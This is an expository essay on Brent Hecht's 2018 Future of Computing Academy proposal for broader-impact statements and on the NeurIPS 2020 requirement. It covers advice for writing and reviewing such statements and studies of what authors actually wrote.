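# Brent Hecht and the NeurIPS Broader Impact Statement

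## From the 2018 proposal to the NeurIPS 2020 requirement

A broader impact statement is a passage in a research paper that describes the work's possible good and bad effects on society. In February 2020, the organizers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference, announced that authors would have to include one in every paper submitted that year. In 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and eleven co-authors had urged peer reviewers throughout computing to demand much the same thing, and NeurIPS referred authors to Hecht's writing for guidance. It is harder to establish whether the proposal caused the requirement.

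Hecht chaired the Future of Computing Academy (FCA), a group of early-career researchers and professionals within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major professional society. At the group's first meeting, in June 2017, many members agreed that computing researchers had to do more about the harms of their inventions. After several months of discussion, they decided to pursue this change through peer review.

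In peer review, other researchers read a submission before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. NeurIPS received 9,454 submissions in 2020 and accepted 1,900, according to the blog post *My Criteria for Reviewing Papers* (2020). More than 20,000 people registered to attend, according to the conference's general chair, Larochelle (2020), in *Press Statement*. When a conference rejects four papers in five, authors have good reason to supply whatever its reviewers ask for. The FCA's members wanted to use this influence over authors, which required no new law or budget.

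### The FCA proposal

The FCA posted the proposal on its blog on 29 March 2018, and the text later came out as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* by Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021). They began by criticizing their own field. Researchers who automate a task write about the drudgery they will remove, those who generate audio and video praise the quality of the output, and those who study online piecework point to lower costs. Few of them mention lost jobs, faked footage or pay below the minimum wage. Hecht and colleagues compared this to a medical profession that wrote up the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects, and they called it a "serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse". The complaint is partly about scholarship, because an author who cites only the evidence for good effects is being selective.

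Hecht and his co-authors proposed that reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Since authors already promoted the benefits of their work, in practice this meant requiring them to discuss the harms. Authors would have to support each claimed impact, probably by citing reputable journalism or earlier research in computing or other fields. The proposers suggested a section near the end of the paper, next to limitations and future work, under a title such as "Broader Impacts".

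Hecht and colleagues recommended a "big tent" approach to judging what was "reasonable", in which reviewers would at first accept a wide range of good-faith discussions while norms developed. As a provisional test, they suggested that a paper should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. Any reviewer could apply the proposal in their next review and cite the post as justification. The FCA labeled the post a contribution to discussion, so it never had the standing of ACM policy. Hecht and colleagues also asked technology journalists to put the same questions to companies, whose products reach the public without peer review.

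They expected five things to follow:

- Papers would become more rigorous, because authors could no longer report only the convenient evidence.
- Researchers would change what they built so as to tilt it toward benefit.
- The computing community would give more support to government policies that limit the harms of technology.
- Researchers would have a stronger incentive to work on reducing those harms.
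- Computing researchers would engage more with social science, where people have long studied the effects of interventions and the limits on predicting them.

The authors presented the effect on researchers as a hypothesis, and they had no trial of the rule to report.

Hecht and colleagues thought honest accounting would also show that some research, taken on its own, does more harm than good. They wanted researchers in that position to look first for a technical change, a policy or further study that would reduce the harm, and believed most projects could become net beneficial this way. If expected harm still outweighed expected benefit even with possible remedies, they said, reviewers of grant proposals should be "very critical", since taxpayers should not have to fund work that will hurt them. Conferences should still publish the papers, but employers and tenure committees should hold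 a record of choosing harmful projects against a researcher, much as they would plagiarism.

This answer spares reviewers from acting as censors, but it also moves a much heavier penalty elsewhere, and the proposal sets out no procedure for deciding whose body of work counts as "anti-social". Plagiarism is comparatively easy to prove, whereas economists might disagree for years about whether a decade of work on automation, for example, has done more harm than good.

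Hecht and colleagues took most seriously the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They granted the uncertainty but replied that researchers already accept it whenever they justify a project by predicting its benefits. They added that many harms are foreseeable, such as the threat self-driving vehicles pose to jobs, which had been obvious for years. The comedian Kumail Nanjiani had complained on Twitter that people at technology companies had no answer, not even a rehearsed one, to questions about the dangers of what they were making. Hecht and colleagues wrote that they could think of such questions too if a comedian could.

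The point about consistency is hard to reject for anyone who opens a paper with its benefits to society, though a researcher can avoid it by dropping those claims and not discussing society at all. The appeal to foreseeable harms is weaker. Hecht and his co-authors chose cases in which the harm was already well known, and these cannot show how many harms a researcher would miss at the time of writing. They were more candid about the likely quality of the impact statements, predicting that some researchers would paste the same boilerplate into paper after paper, but that even this would be better than silence.

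### Reactions in 2018

Axios reported in *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) that the proposal set off a long and combative thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter wrote that engineers "are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role". Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student in Sydney, worked on re-identification, a technique for following a person from one camera to the next. It could help a parent find a lost child or help a government watch everyone. Zheng complained to Axios that people with bad intentions can always misuse new technology and that researchers cannot control them.

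That is true, but Hecht and colleagues had asked for disclosure and remedies, which do not require control over how the research is used. An author who cannot stop a government from using re-identification can still write that a government might use it, and can name the law that would restrain that use. The commenter's worry about competence is more serious, and it came up again in 2020.

Hecht also had supporters. Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at the AI company OpenAI, called researchers' reluctance to discuss consequences a shocking abdication of responsibility. Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who helped create the object detection system YOLO, called it moral laziness. Redmon had already put a note on researchers' duty to consider harm into a technical paper, after a member of the military expressed excitement about using the algorithm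 on drone footage. That July, Hecht told an audience that computing researchers could tell their grandchildren, like people in the oil and tobacco industries, that they "were just doing our jobs", or that theirs was the generation that took responsibility.

Several researchers told Axios that the 2016 US election and advances in AI had made the issue urgent. So by the summer of 2018 Hecht was the most visible advocate of a view that others had reached independently, which makes it harder to trace the NeurIPS rule to a single text.

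### The 2020 call and FAQ

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) lists the requirement as one of eight changes. Larochelle signed the call with the program chairs Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato. To provide "a balanced perspective", authors had to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. They were to discuss "both positive and negative outcomes".

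Under the NeurIPS (2020) FAQ, the section did not count toward the eight-page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that a broader impact discussion was not applicable. The chairs supplied a sentence they could use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Other authors could follow a short template covering possible benefits, possible harms and the consequences of a system's failure.

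The chairs said that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of this section. Reviewers would only check whether authors had dealt with broader impact adequately, and NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) let them answer yes, no or only partially. On the same form, reviewers would separately say whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, such as methods or data that reinforce unfair bias. They were to keep their score independent of that answer. If the area chair, the senior reviewer in charge of the paper, shared the concern, the paper would go to a separate ethics review by experts in ethics and machine learning.

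The organizers seem to have worked some of this out as they went along. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), the communications chair, Michael Littman, said in February that statements would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to protect authors' anonymity. But the organizers, in an FAQ they kept updating until October, told authors to include the section in the version that reviewers would read.

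Set side by side, the two schemes agree about what authors should write and disagree about nearly everything that happens afterward.

| | Hecht and colleagues, 2018 | NeurIPS, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must write | Authors of any computing paper or grant proposal whose reviewers adopt the rule | All authors who submit to the conference |
| What they must cover | All reasonable impacts, good and bad, with supporting citations | Ethical aspects and societal consequences, good and bad; no rule on citations |
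| Theoretical work | No exemption | Opt-out allowed |
| A poor statement | Possible ground for rejection, with leniency at first | Never the sole ground for rejection |
| Harmful work | Publish, but count the choice of project against the researcher | Possible rejection on ethical grounds |

Hecht and his colleagues had wanted even researchers doing work as general as speeding up data storage and graphics processors to discuss privacy, since cheap storage lets companies keep everything they learn about their users. Under the NeurIPS FAQ, those researchers could plausibly have opted out.

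The 2018 proposal and the NeurIPS requirement differed more fundamentally over rejection. Hecht and colleagues wrote that under their rule reviewers would reject many health papers for misrepresenting their impacts, while a paper on harmful work could still be published if it was candid about the harm. NeurIPS, by contrast, did not let reviewers reject a paper for a thin impact statement, but it reserved the right to reject work on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

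The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2020), in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, thought this made it slightly safer for an author to keep quiet about a danger that reviewers would probably overlook. If the author describes the danger well, a reviewer may flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers may then recommend against it. Strictly speaking, the paper would not be rejected for its statement, but the statement would have prompted the ethics review. The FCA's scheme, though severe, gives authors no such reason for silence at publication, but its threat to their careers might give them one later.

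### First reactions to the requirement

Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". According to VentureBeat, Grosse thought the subject should be left to researchers who specialize in ethics or social impact, and suggested that NeurIPS instead require its corporate sponsors to publish statements on their own broader impact. Redmon, who had already quit computer vision research over its possible dangers, disagreed, saying that virtually no work on facial recognition would get published if people took broader impact seriously.

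Deborah Raji, a fellow at the AI Now Institute at New York University, called the rules a step in the right direction. Raji argued that companies have such a large presence in AI research that a method can go from paper to product very quickly, so its inventors should think early about how others will interpret and use it. Leaving the matter to ethics specialists, Raji said, was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Raji also accepted part of the critics' case, because computer science courses had given students little vocabulary for the task, and attributed some of the alarm to this.

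Readers of an online forum were similarly divided in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. One called the change promising but warned that, without guidance, authors would interpret the task in very different ways. Another expected some papers to gain "extra fluff sections" but still considered the rule a small win.

Evidence from another field partly supports Grosse. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews they said they had felt out of their depth. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists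 from other disciplines. The result is stronger evidence against asking researchers to do this alone and without instruction than against asking them at all.

Grosse and Raji also judged the rule by different measures. Grosse was thinking of the statements, which might well be shallow, and Raji of the habits of the people who write them. Writing even a shallow statement could be the first time an author thought about the impact of their work. Which measure matters depends on the requirement's purpose, and Prunkl and colleagues found that NeurIPS had explained little about precisely what that was. It might have been to raise awareness, anticipate harms or catch unethical research. Hullman went through the official material and attended related workshops to find out, and got the impression that the organizers had not yet reached a clear consensus.

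### How much of the requirement came from Hecht

The strongest evidence of influence is in the NeurIPS FAQ, where the chairs recommended the FCA proposal to authors unsure how to write the section, for "additional motivation and general guidance". They also recommended a 2020 blog post by Hecht on writing the statements and a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group at Oxford. The blog post cannot have inspired the requirement, because Hecht wrote it to help authors comply. The proposal could have, because it came out almost two years before the call and named the conference, under its old abbreviation NIPS, among the venues that would have to decide what to do with harmful papers. The word "motivation" suggests that the chairs accepted at least some of the proposal's reasoning, but they may have looked for reading to recommend only after deciding on the requirement.

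Later scholars have written that the requirement mirrored the proposal, and Prunkl and colleagues name Hecht and his co-authors as the most notable earlier advocates of such statements. The resemblance could have other sources. The US National Science Foundation already judged grant applications partly on their "broader impacts", as Hecht and colleagues pointed out, and several ACM conferences on networking already examined the ethics of research involving users or their data. The shared name is therefore weak evidence that the proposal influenced NeurIPS. However, NeurIPS and the FCA both called on authors to write about harms as well as benefits, which grant applications usually did not require.

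The organizers' stated reasons don't establish whether Hecht's proposal led to the requirement either. In their announcement, which Prunkl and colleagues quote, they wrote that the field's growing effect on society made it necessary to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products. That reasoning fits Hecht's views, but it also fits Redmon's and Clark's. The call, the FAQ and the reviewer guidelines contain no account of where the idea came from, and direct causation is undocumented.

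Raji offered a different explanation at the time, telling VentureBeat that the rule may have been a response to ethically questionable papers at conferences the previous year, such as one on an algorithm that generates comments and could spread misinformation on social media. The organizers of a workshop at the December 2020 NeurIPS conference gave a similar history in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, writing that the requirement followed growing concern about harmful research, including research that NeurIPS itself had published. Raji was one of the five organizers, so this is not independent confirmation. The two explanations are compatible, since embarrassing papers could have persuaded the chairs that they had to act, and the FCA proposal could have been the most developed suggestion available.

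Hecht spoke at that workshop on 12 December 2020, on a panel about ethical oversight in peer review. The other panelists were Sarah Brown of the University of Rhode Island, the philosopher Heather Douglas of Michigan State University and Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, who was the conference's ethics advisor. The panel discussed whether measures such as broader impact statements work. Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* includes a recording of the session but no written account of what each panelist argued. The invitation is good evidence that people close to the requirement regarded Hecht as an authority on it by the end of the year, though it came from the workshop's organizers rather than the program chairs who had written the rule.

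## Writing and reviewing a statement by Hecht's advice

Hecht's advice on impact statements is spread over two texts, the FCA proposal of 2018 and the blog post of 2020. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, describe the post's suggestions as high-level and single out its advice to begin early. In working order, the steps are:

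1. Start writing while the project can still change (2020 post).
2. List the reasonable impacts, good and bad (FCA proposal).
3. Support each claimed impact with citations (FCA proposal).
4. Name technical changes, policies or further research that would reduce the harms (FCA proposal).
5. Argue that the work will do more good than harm, if the evidence allows it (FCA proposal).

One of the proposal's hypothetical cases can be followed through all five steps. In it, researchers ask a government agency to fund robots that would automate home care for older adults and people with physical disabilities. Hecht and colleagues expected such an application to promise cheaper care and fewer "repetitive" tasks, and to leave out the workers who might lose their jobs. Home healthcare employed over one million people in the United States alone.

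### Starting early

A team that starts its statement early can still adapt the project, according to Nanayakkara and colleagues' account of Hecht's post. The robot team's most important decision is probably whether the machine assists a human aide or works alone in the client's home. The team can choose either while planning. By the week of the deadline, it has built the hardware and run the experiments, so it can only describe the consequences.

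Conference rules make Hecht's advice hard to follow. Prunkl and colleagues point out that researchers have finished their work by the time they submit a paper, whereas funders and ethics boards ask their questions near the start. The advice therefore fits a grant application better than a conference paper, unless researchers keep a draft of the statement from the start of the project.

An early draft will also miss things. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, quote David Collingridge's 1982 dilemma that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is easy to change, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. This is a reason to revise the statement as results come in rather than to delay writing it.

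### Choosing and supporting the impacts

The proposal's first test of a "reasonable" impact is whether a relevant harm has received significant media coverage, which takes perhaps an afternoon to check. Job losses from automation and the loss of human company both pass easily. On the latter, Hecht and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article by Sherry Turkle on why robots cannot be good friends to children. In another case, about technology for disabled people, they note that a device that replaces a paid helper also removes a social contact the user may have valued. Privacy harms also pass if the robot has cameras.

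The test sets only a minimum, because journalists mostly cover harms that have already happened or that make a good story. The team would learn little from a news search about how often its robot might drop a client, and it knows more about that risk than any reporter does. The template that NeurIPS offered authors in 2020 would cover this harm, because it included a question about the consequences of a system's failure.

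The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading venue, uses a different test. Under its *Research Ethics* policy, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications, but they need not comprehensively cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Researchers who make data storage cheaper would have to discuss surveillance under Hecht's test, because newspapers have written about it, but under ICML's they could argue that it is outside their scope. The robot team could not argue this about job loss, which would follow directly from the robot's success.

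Hecht and colleagues want citations for benefits too, and complain that reviewers tolerate vague claims about them. The robot team therefore has to support its promise of cheaper care as carefully as the threat to jobs. Employment statistics show how many workers are exposed, but to estimate how many would lose work, the team needs labor economists, who have studied earlier automation. It also needs social scientists to assess whether clients would miss their aides, since a roboticist's guess about that is not very reliable.

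Evidence about a harm can also weaken a claimed benefit. In the proposal's blockchain case, a researcher promotes the technology as a way to help developing countries. But blockchains use a great deal of energy, which contributes to climate change, and climate change will seriously harm many of the same countries. The home-care robot has a similar problem, because much of the money it saves clients would be wages that aides no longer earn.

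Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, suggests moving the whole broader impacts discussion into the related work section, where authors already know how to find and cite other people's research. Critics of a technology have less reason than its inventors to say as little as possible about its impacts, and authors often write the related work section early. A commenter replied that authors would cite any critical paper they could find at the deadline and copy one another's citations. Hullman was less pessimistic and thought an experiment could compare the two formats, but neither of them had data. The commenter's worry also applies to Hecht's citation rule, because a reviewer still has to check that the cited source supports the claim.

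### Mitigation and net benefit

The proposal's example of crowdwork, or online piecework, suggests where to look for remedies. The known harm is very low pay. Ideally, the researcher designs the system to reduce this harm. The researcher can also call for other technology or policy, such as minimum wage laws that cover contingent work, and should make sure the system is still useful when workers earn more.

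That last check is the most probing because it shows whether the benefit depends on the harm. The robot team can ask whether a care agency would still buy the machine if it kept all its aides. If not, the agency would be recovering the robot's price by cutting jobs, and a sentence recommending retraining won't change that.

ACL Rolling Review, a peer review system for research on language technology, also advises authors in its checklist to consider citing earlier work on mitigation, such as restricting access to a model or monitoring it for misuse. Mitigation strategies can carry risks of their own, and Boyarskaya and colleagues counted it as an encouraging sign when authors discussed those risks.

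Hecht and colleagues advise authors to argue in a paper that its benefits outweigh its harms, but do not require it. They do require the argument in a grant proposal like the robot team's, where applicants must show either that the project is beneficial on balance or what additional work would make it so. Boyarskaya and colleagues list an emphasis on net impact among the concerning trends in the statements they read, because authors used it to play down harms or to offset them with unrelated benefits. It is safer to make the case by saying who gains and who loses. For example, cheaper care helps clients but does not help an aide who has lost a job, unless someone arranges compensation.

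### A weak and a strong statement

Both statements below are illustrations. This one is weak:

> Our robot will reduce the cost of home care and free caregivers from repetitive tasks. As with any technology, malicious actors could misuse it, and those who deploy it should do so responsibly. We believe the benefits far outweigh the risks.

This one is much stronger:

> Our robot could lower the cost of home care, though we have not measured by how much. It could also put aides out of work, though we do not know how many. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts over one million home healthcare workers in the United States, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue in *The Second Machine Age* that automation can leave some workers worse off even as it makes a country richer. Clients might also lose company they value. We therefore built the robot to lift and fetch under an aide's direction, and we plan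 to test video calls like those Yarosh and colleagues studied between parents and children. If agencies cut staff anyway, they could pay for retraining out of the savings. We expect a net benefit where aides work alongside the robot, but we do not claim one where it replaces them.

The weak statement would fit almost any robotics paper. The only harm it mentions comes from unnamed bad actors, although the robot would threaten jobs even when used as intended, and it leaves all responsibility to whoever deploys the machine. The strong statement names the people affected and makes claims a reader can check or dispute. It also reports a design choice that the authors could have made only by thinking about aides before building the robot. However, it doesn't mention dropped clients, and the general book about automation it cites is thin evidence about care work.

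### When a more structured guide helps

Hecht's steps work best when authors can already see whom their research will affect. Many cannot, and the Centre for the Governance of AI's *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* may help them more. In it, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues offered unofficial suggestions and hoped that writing the statements would build machine learning researchers' expertise in governing technology. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, the guide contains guiding questions, several example statements and an "Impact Stack", which helps authors think systematically through the layers of a technology's impact. Hullman noted that most of the guide's good examples include citations, so its approach to evidence is close to Hecht's.

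Suppose a team has improved the algorithm robots use to grip objects. It can look for the people affected by asking which robots might use the algorithm, which agencies might buy those robots, and whom those agencies employ. These questions lead to home-care aides, the people Hecht's case begins with. Searching the news for harms caused by gripping algorithms would not help.

Prunkl and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the guide, warn that overly prescriptive instructions could produce boilerplate, while too little guidance could produce poor statements. Lists of topics can also leave out important harms. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers lists eight areas of particular concern, including safety, surveillance and the environment, but not employment. An author who relied on the list could therefore describe the home-care robot without mentioning aides.

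A newcomer with a deadline, or a theorist whose work is far from any application, will probably find the guide's questions and examples more useful than Hecht's advice. His advice is more useful to a team still planning an applied project, especially if the project's likely harms are already in the news.

### Judging the disclosure

Many NeurIPS authors also review papers, so Hecht's 2020 post gave them advice on reviewing too. In a passage that Hullman quotes, Hecht told them that "it's not your job as a reviewer to judge submissions for their impacts". He said they should instead judge how rigorously a submission discloses its impacts. He attributed this view to the FCA proposal and added that the NeurIPS leadership should probably address the matter directly.

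By this standard, a reviewer should find the first sample statement inadequate even if they would love to see robots take over home care, and should accept the second even if they think such robots would be a disaster. In many cases, Hecht and colleagues asked only that the paper list an impact, and they did not expect authors and reviewers to agree on whether it was good or bad.

It is hard to judge whether a statement is complete without also judging the impacts themselves. A reviewer who says that an author has left out a serious harm must have some view of which harms are serious. The press test helps because the reviewer can point to published coverage instead of relying on personal politics. The distinction mostly disappears for grant proposals, because reviewers have to judge impacts in order to be hard on projects that would do net harm.

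Under the big tent approach, reviewers should accept a good-faith statement even if they would have weighed the harms differently or chosen different ones. They can also tell authors what is missing, which NeurIPS now encourages. Hecht and colleagues conceded that some papers would bear an unfair share of the burden while standards were unsettled, and expected that their own might be among them. This unevenness may last. Prunkl and colleagues report that ethics boards' assessments still vary widely, even though the boards have long assessed a narrower question, the risks to research participants.

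### Whether silence is safer

Hullman's objection, that a candid statement can prompt an ethics flag, is strongest when an author has spent years on a topic and knows of a danger that no reviewer would notice. The FCA's stricter rule would not solve this, because reviewers cannot penalize an omission they do not notice. The press test would not solve it either, because it catches only harms that are already public. Authors therefore have the most incentive to leave out the dangers that readers would learn the most from.

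The risk to authors in 2020 was small. According to the program chairs' figures, which Hullman quotes, thirteen papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics reviewers, or about one in every 700 submissions. The chairs rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. For some of the seven, they wanted the impact section thoroughly revised to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly. Those authors might have avoided the revision by being more candid at the start. But four rejections out of thirteen would worry anyone who expected their paper to be flagged, and the figures do not show whether candid statements prompted any of the rejections.

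Later rules have made it somewhat riskier for authors to leave out possible harms and somewhat safer to disclose them. Hullman reported in 2024 that ICML offered a stock sentence to authors with little to discuss, but warned them that their statement would be apparent if someone later flagged the paper for ethics review. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook instructs reviewers that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for disclosing possible negative impacts. Reviewers flag potential violations of the conference's code of ethics, and authors can respond to the ethics reviewers' comments. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

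Under those rules, the robot team risks little by admitting that aides may lose work. Reviewers are more likely to flag the cameras in a client's bedroom, so it would help to explain how the team obtained consent and secured the recordings. An author who discloses a serious danger without having a remedy for it still takes a risk.

Some of the pressure to play down risks comes from outside the conference. Prunkl and colleagues note that companies have commercial and legal reasons to do so, and a lenient reviewer is little help to an author whose employer objects to the statement. They suggest awarding prizes for conscientious statements and encouraging other researchers to cite the good ones, to give authors a reason to be candid.

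## What authors wrote in 2020

About 9% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2020 had no broader impact section, and most of the others had one of about 100 words. The program chairs published these figures in a review of the process, which Hullman quotes. They rejected no paper for omitting the section, but said they would require it in the final version of every accepted paper. Some authors who omitted it may have thought it wasn't required yet, since the communications chair had said in February that only final versions would carry the statements.

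The chairs also recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed only thirteen papers. Four were rejected and seven were conditionally accepted, which leaves two unaccounted for. Flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers, so probably more than thirteen raised concerns. The accepted papers, which anyone can read, are the best evidence of what authors wrote.

### Length and opt-outs

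In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues extracted the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The sample statement that NeurIPS had recommended to authors was not much longer, at 191 words. Statements in accepted papers were somewhat longer than the 100 words typical of submissions. Authors may have expanded them before publication, or stronger papers may have had longer statements from the start.

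To count opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and labeled the 361 shorter ones by hand. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of papers. This included 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous, such as one that mentioned that the method "brings risk" without elaborating. A stricter or looser reading of the ambiguous statements would give between 7% and 11%. The count could also miss authors who took more than 60 words to explain that the question did not apply to them.

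The differences between fields were much larger than this uncertainty:

| Subject area | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Authors mostly used the opt-out as NeurIPS had intended, and three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they were exempt under the FAQ. The exemption for general-purpose methods is harder to defend. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of sentiment classifiers, which developers built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent.

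Among applied papers, impact statements averaged 166 words in computer vision and 340 in natural language processing. A single paper accounts for much of the gap, but the language papers still averaged 223 words without it. Redmon had quit computer vision over its possible dangers, so one might have expected authors in that field to have more to discuss.

### From two words to 4,337

The shortest statements read, in full, "Not applicable". One is in Joong-Ho Won's paper on the proximity operator of the matrix perspective function, a mathematical tool for optimization. This was a reasonable answer, because the FAQ allowed it and it is hard to imagine a newspaper story that would have changed it.

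The language paper that pulled up the average, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The paper introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues listed benefits such as help with writing code and answering questions, then concentrated on harms. They said they did not necessarily think the harms were greater but wanted to "stimulate efforts to study and mitigate them". Most of the section is about deliberate misuse and about bias, fairness and representation, with a shorter discussion of energy use. A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS (2020) published thought the section could have made a great paper by itself.

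The GPT-3 paper went on to win one of the conference's best paper awards despite its candor about harm. This offers only a little reassurance to authors who share Hullman's worry that silence is safer, because GPT-3 was a famous result and reviewers would have thought of misuse anyway. The team was also much better equipped to write about harm than a doctoral student with a week to the deadline. Its 31 authors included Jack Clark, who had defended the FCA proposal in 2018, and some of them had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

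### Which harms authors named

Nanayakkara and colleagues hand-coded 300 of the broader impact statements for the kinds of impact that authors mentioned, how they expressed them and what remedies they recommended. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19.3%, the environment and interpretability in about 10% each, and labor in 6.3%. Ashurst and colleagues counted words across all the statements and found that the same topics were the most common, with "privacy" appearing 403 times.

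Machine learning researchers already studied these topics. Bias, robustness and privacy all have a technical literature that an author can cite without leaving the field. Labor has no such literature, or less of it, and only 19 of the 300 statements (6.3%) mentioned it, even though job losses easily pass the FCA's press test. Many papers in the sample had no plausible connection to anybody's job, so not every omission was an evasion. But the low figure does suggest that authors drew more on their own training than on news coverage when they chose what to discuss.

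Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 statements from preprints before the conference. One team warned that its method could hurt people who earn money labeling data on crowdsourcing sites. More often, authors equated harm with war or mass disaster, or blamed any bad outcome on users' motives. Others used the statement to promote their work. One team wrote that machine learning for robotics could revolutionize technology. The 35 papers were the ones available before a workshop deadline, and their authors may have revised the statements later, so the findings are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes people made than of how common those mistakes were.

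### Positive and negative wording

NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss both good and bad outcomes. To check whether they did, Ashurst and colleagues used WordNet, a database of related English words, to count synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in the statements, leaving out negated uses. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". At least one positive word appeared in 90% of statements, and at least one negative word in 80%.

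The researchers acknowledge that this measure is crude. An author who writes that a method could help hospitals has described a benefit without using any word on the list. The count can also include technical terms, such as "false negatives", that have nothing to do with society. The exact ratio is therefore not very informative, but the hand coding supports the general conclusion. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors left out negative impacts, declared that there were none or mentioned them only briefly.

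### How authors wrote them

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) asked researchers how much work went into their statements, since the statements themselves cannot show this. The two worked at Element AI, a Montreal company. They circulated an anonymous questionnaire through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, and received 50 responses.

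Only 74% of the respondents, or 37 people, had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, and the percentages about writing a statement make sense only for this group. Abuhamad and Rheault report that 83.8% of them (31 people) finished the statement without help from outside their team of co-authors, and that 43.2% (16 people) felt confident or very confident that their statement met the requirement. Respondents who had sought help seemed to have fewer papers rejected, but there were at most six of them, and Abuhamad and Rheault rightly draw no conclusion.

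The great majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and according to Ashurst and colleagues, just under half spent less than one. More than 75% of those who had submitted believed that the statements played no part in reviewers' decisions, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Some were scornful, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels". Others valued the exercise because it made researchers think about the effects of their work.

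Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with all NeurIPS authors, and people who answer a voluntary survey about a new rule may well feel more strongly about it than most. Still, the short writing times fit with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found in their sample, signs that authors had written most of the statements late in their projects. Hecht's advice to start while the project could still change seems to have reached or persuaded few people.

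### How the FCA's predictions fared

Hecht and colleagues had predicted boilerplate, but the first year of the requirement was a poor test of that prediction because authors had no earlier statements to copy. The nearest thing to boilerplate in 2020 came from the organizers' template, which Ashurst and colleagues found some authors followed closely. Ashurst and colleagues did not measure how often authors shared wording, but they published the full set of statements, so someone could compare the texts. One survey respondent expected the problem to grow, since authors could look at previous years' papers for "inspiration".

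The FCA's stronger claim was that even boilerplate would be better than silence. Hecht and his co-authors said that papers at the time almost never considered negative impacts. They gave no count, so there is no proper baseline, but 80% of statements contained a negative word. Even if the synonym count is badly off, that is a very large change from almost never, and they were right in that narrow sense.

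It is less clear that a formulaic mention of harm does any good. Readers learn nothing from being told that any technology can be misused, and Prunkl and colleagues feared that statements which omit or understate risks would give authors and readers a false sense of security. They also worried that researchers would come to see ethics as a box to tick, or resent it. Hecht and colleagues also discouraged boilerplate, because they thought it would make papers less rigorous. Their claim holds up best for statements that are short but specific. Two sentences about data labelers losing work are worth having, and the paper probably would not have included them without the requirement.

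The proposers' hope for more balanced papers therefore came partly true, though authors still emphasized benefits over harms. The proposers had also wanted authors to consider remedies in every paper, even one that would clearly do more good than harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues found recommendations for safe and effective use in 62 statements, or 20.7% of their sample. The share with any kind of remedy could be higher, since an author might call for regulation or further research instead, but it would have to be several times higher to come close to what the FCA asked for. The survey results are not encouraging about closer contact with the social sciences, since only a handful of respondents consulted anyone besides their co-authors, though the survey did not establish whom they consulted.

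The 2020 statements cannot show whether researchers chose different projects, which was the FCA's most important hope. Most authors had started their research before they heard of the requirement. To detect an effect, someone would have to follow researchers for several years and compare them with similar people who never had to write a statement. Later evidence from a different conference gives some reason to doubt that the requirement changed researchers' choices. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 resubmissions of papers with ethics flags from the International Conference on Learning Representations and found that in 83% the authors had not changed the methods or procedures at issue. The statements also cannot show whether computing researchers came to support policies that limit the harms of technology, because an author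 may recommend a law in a paper and never think about it again.

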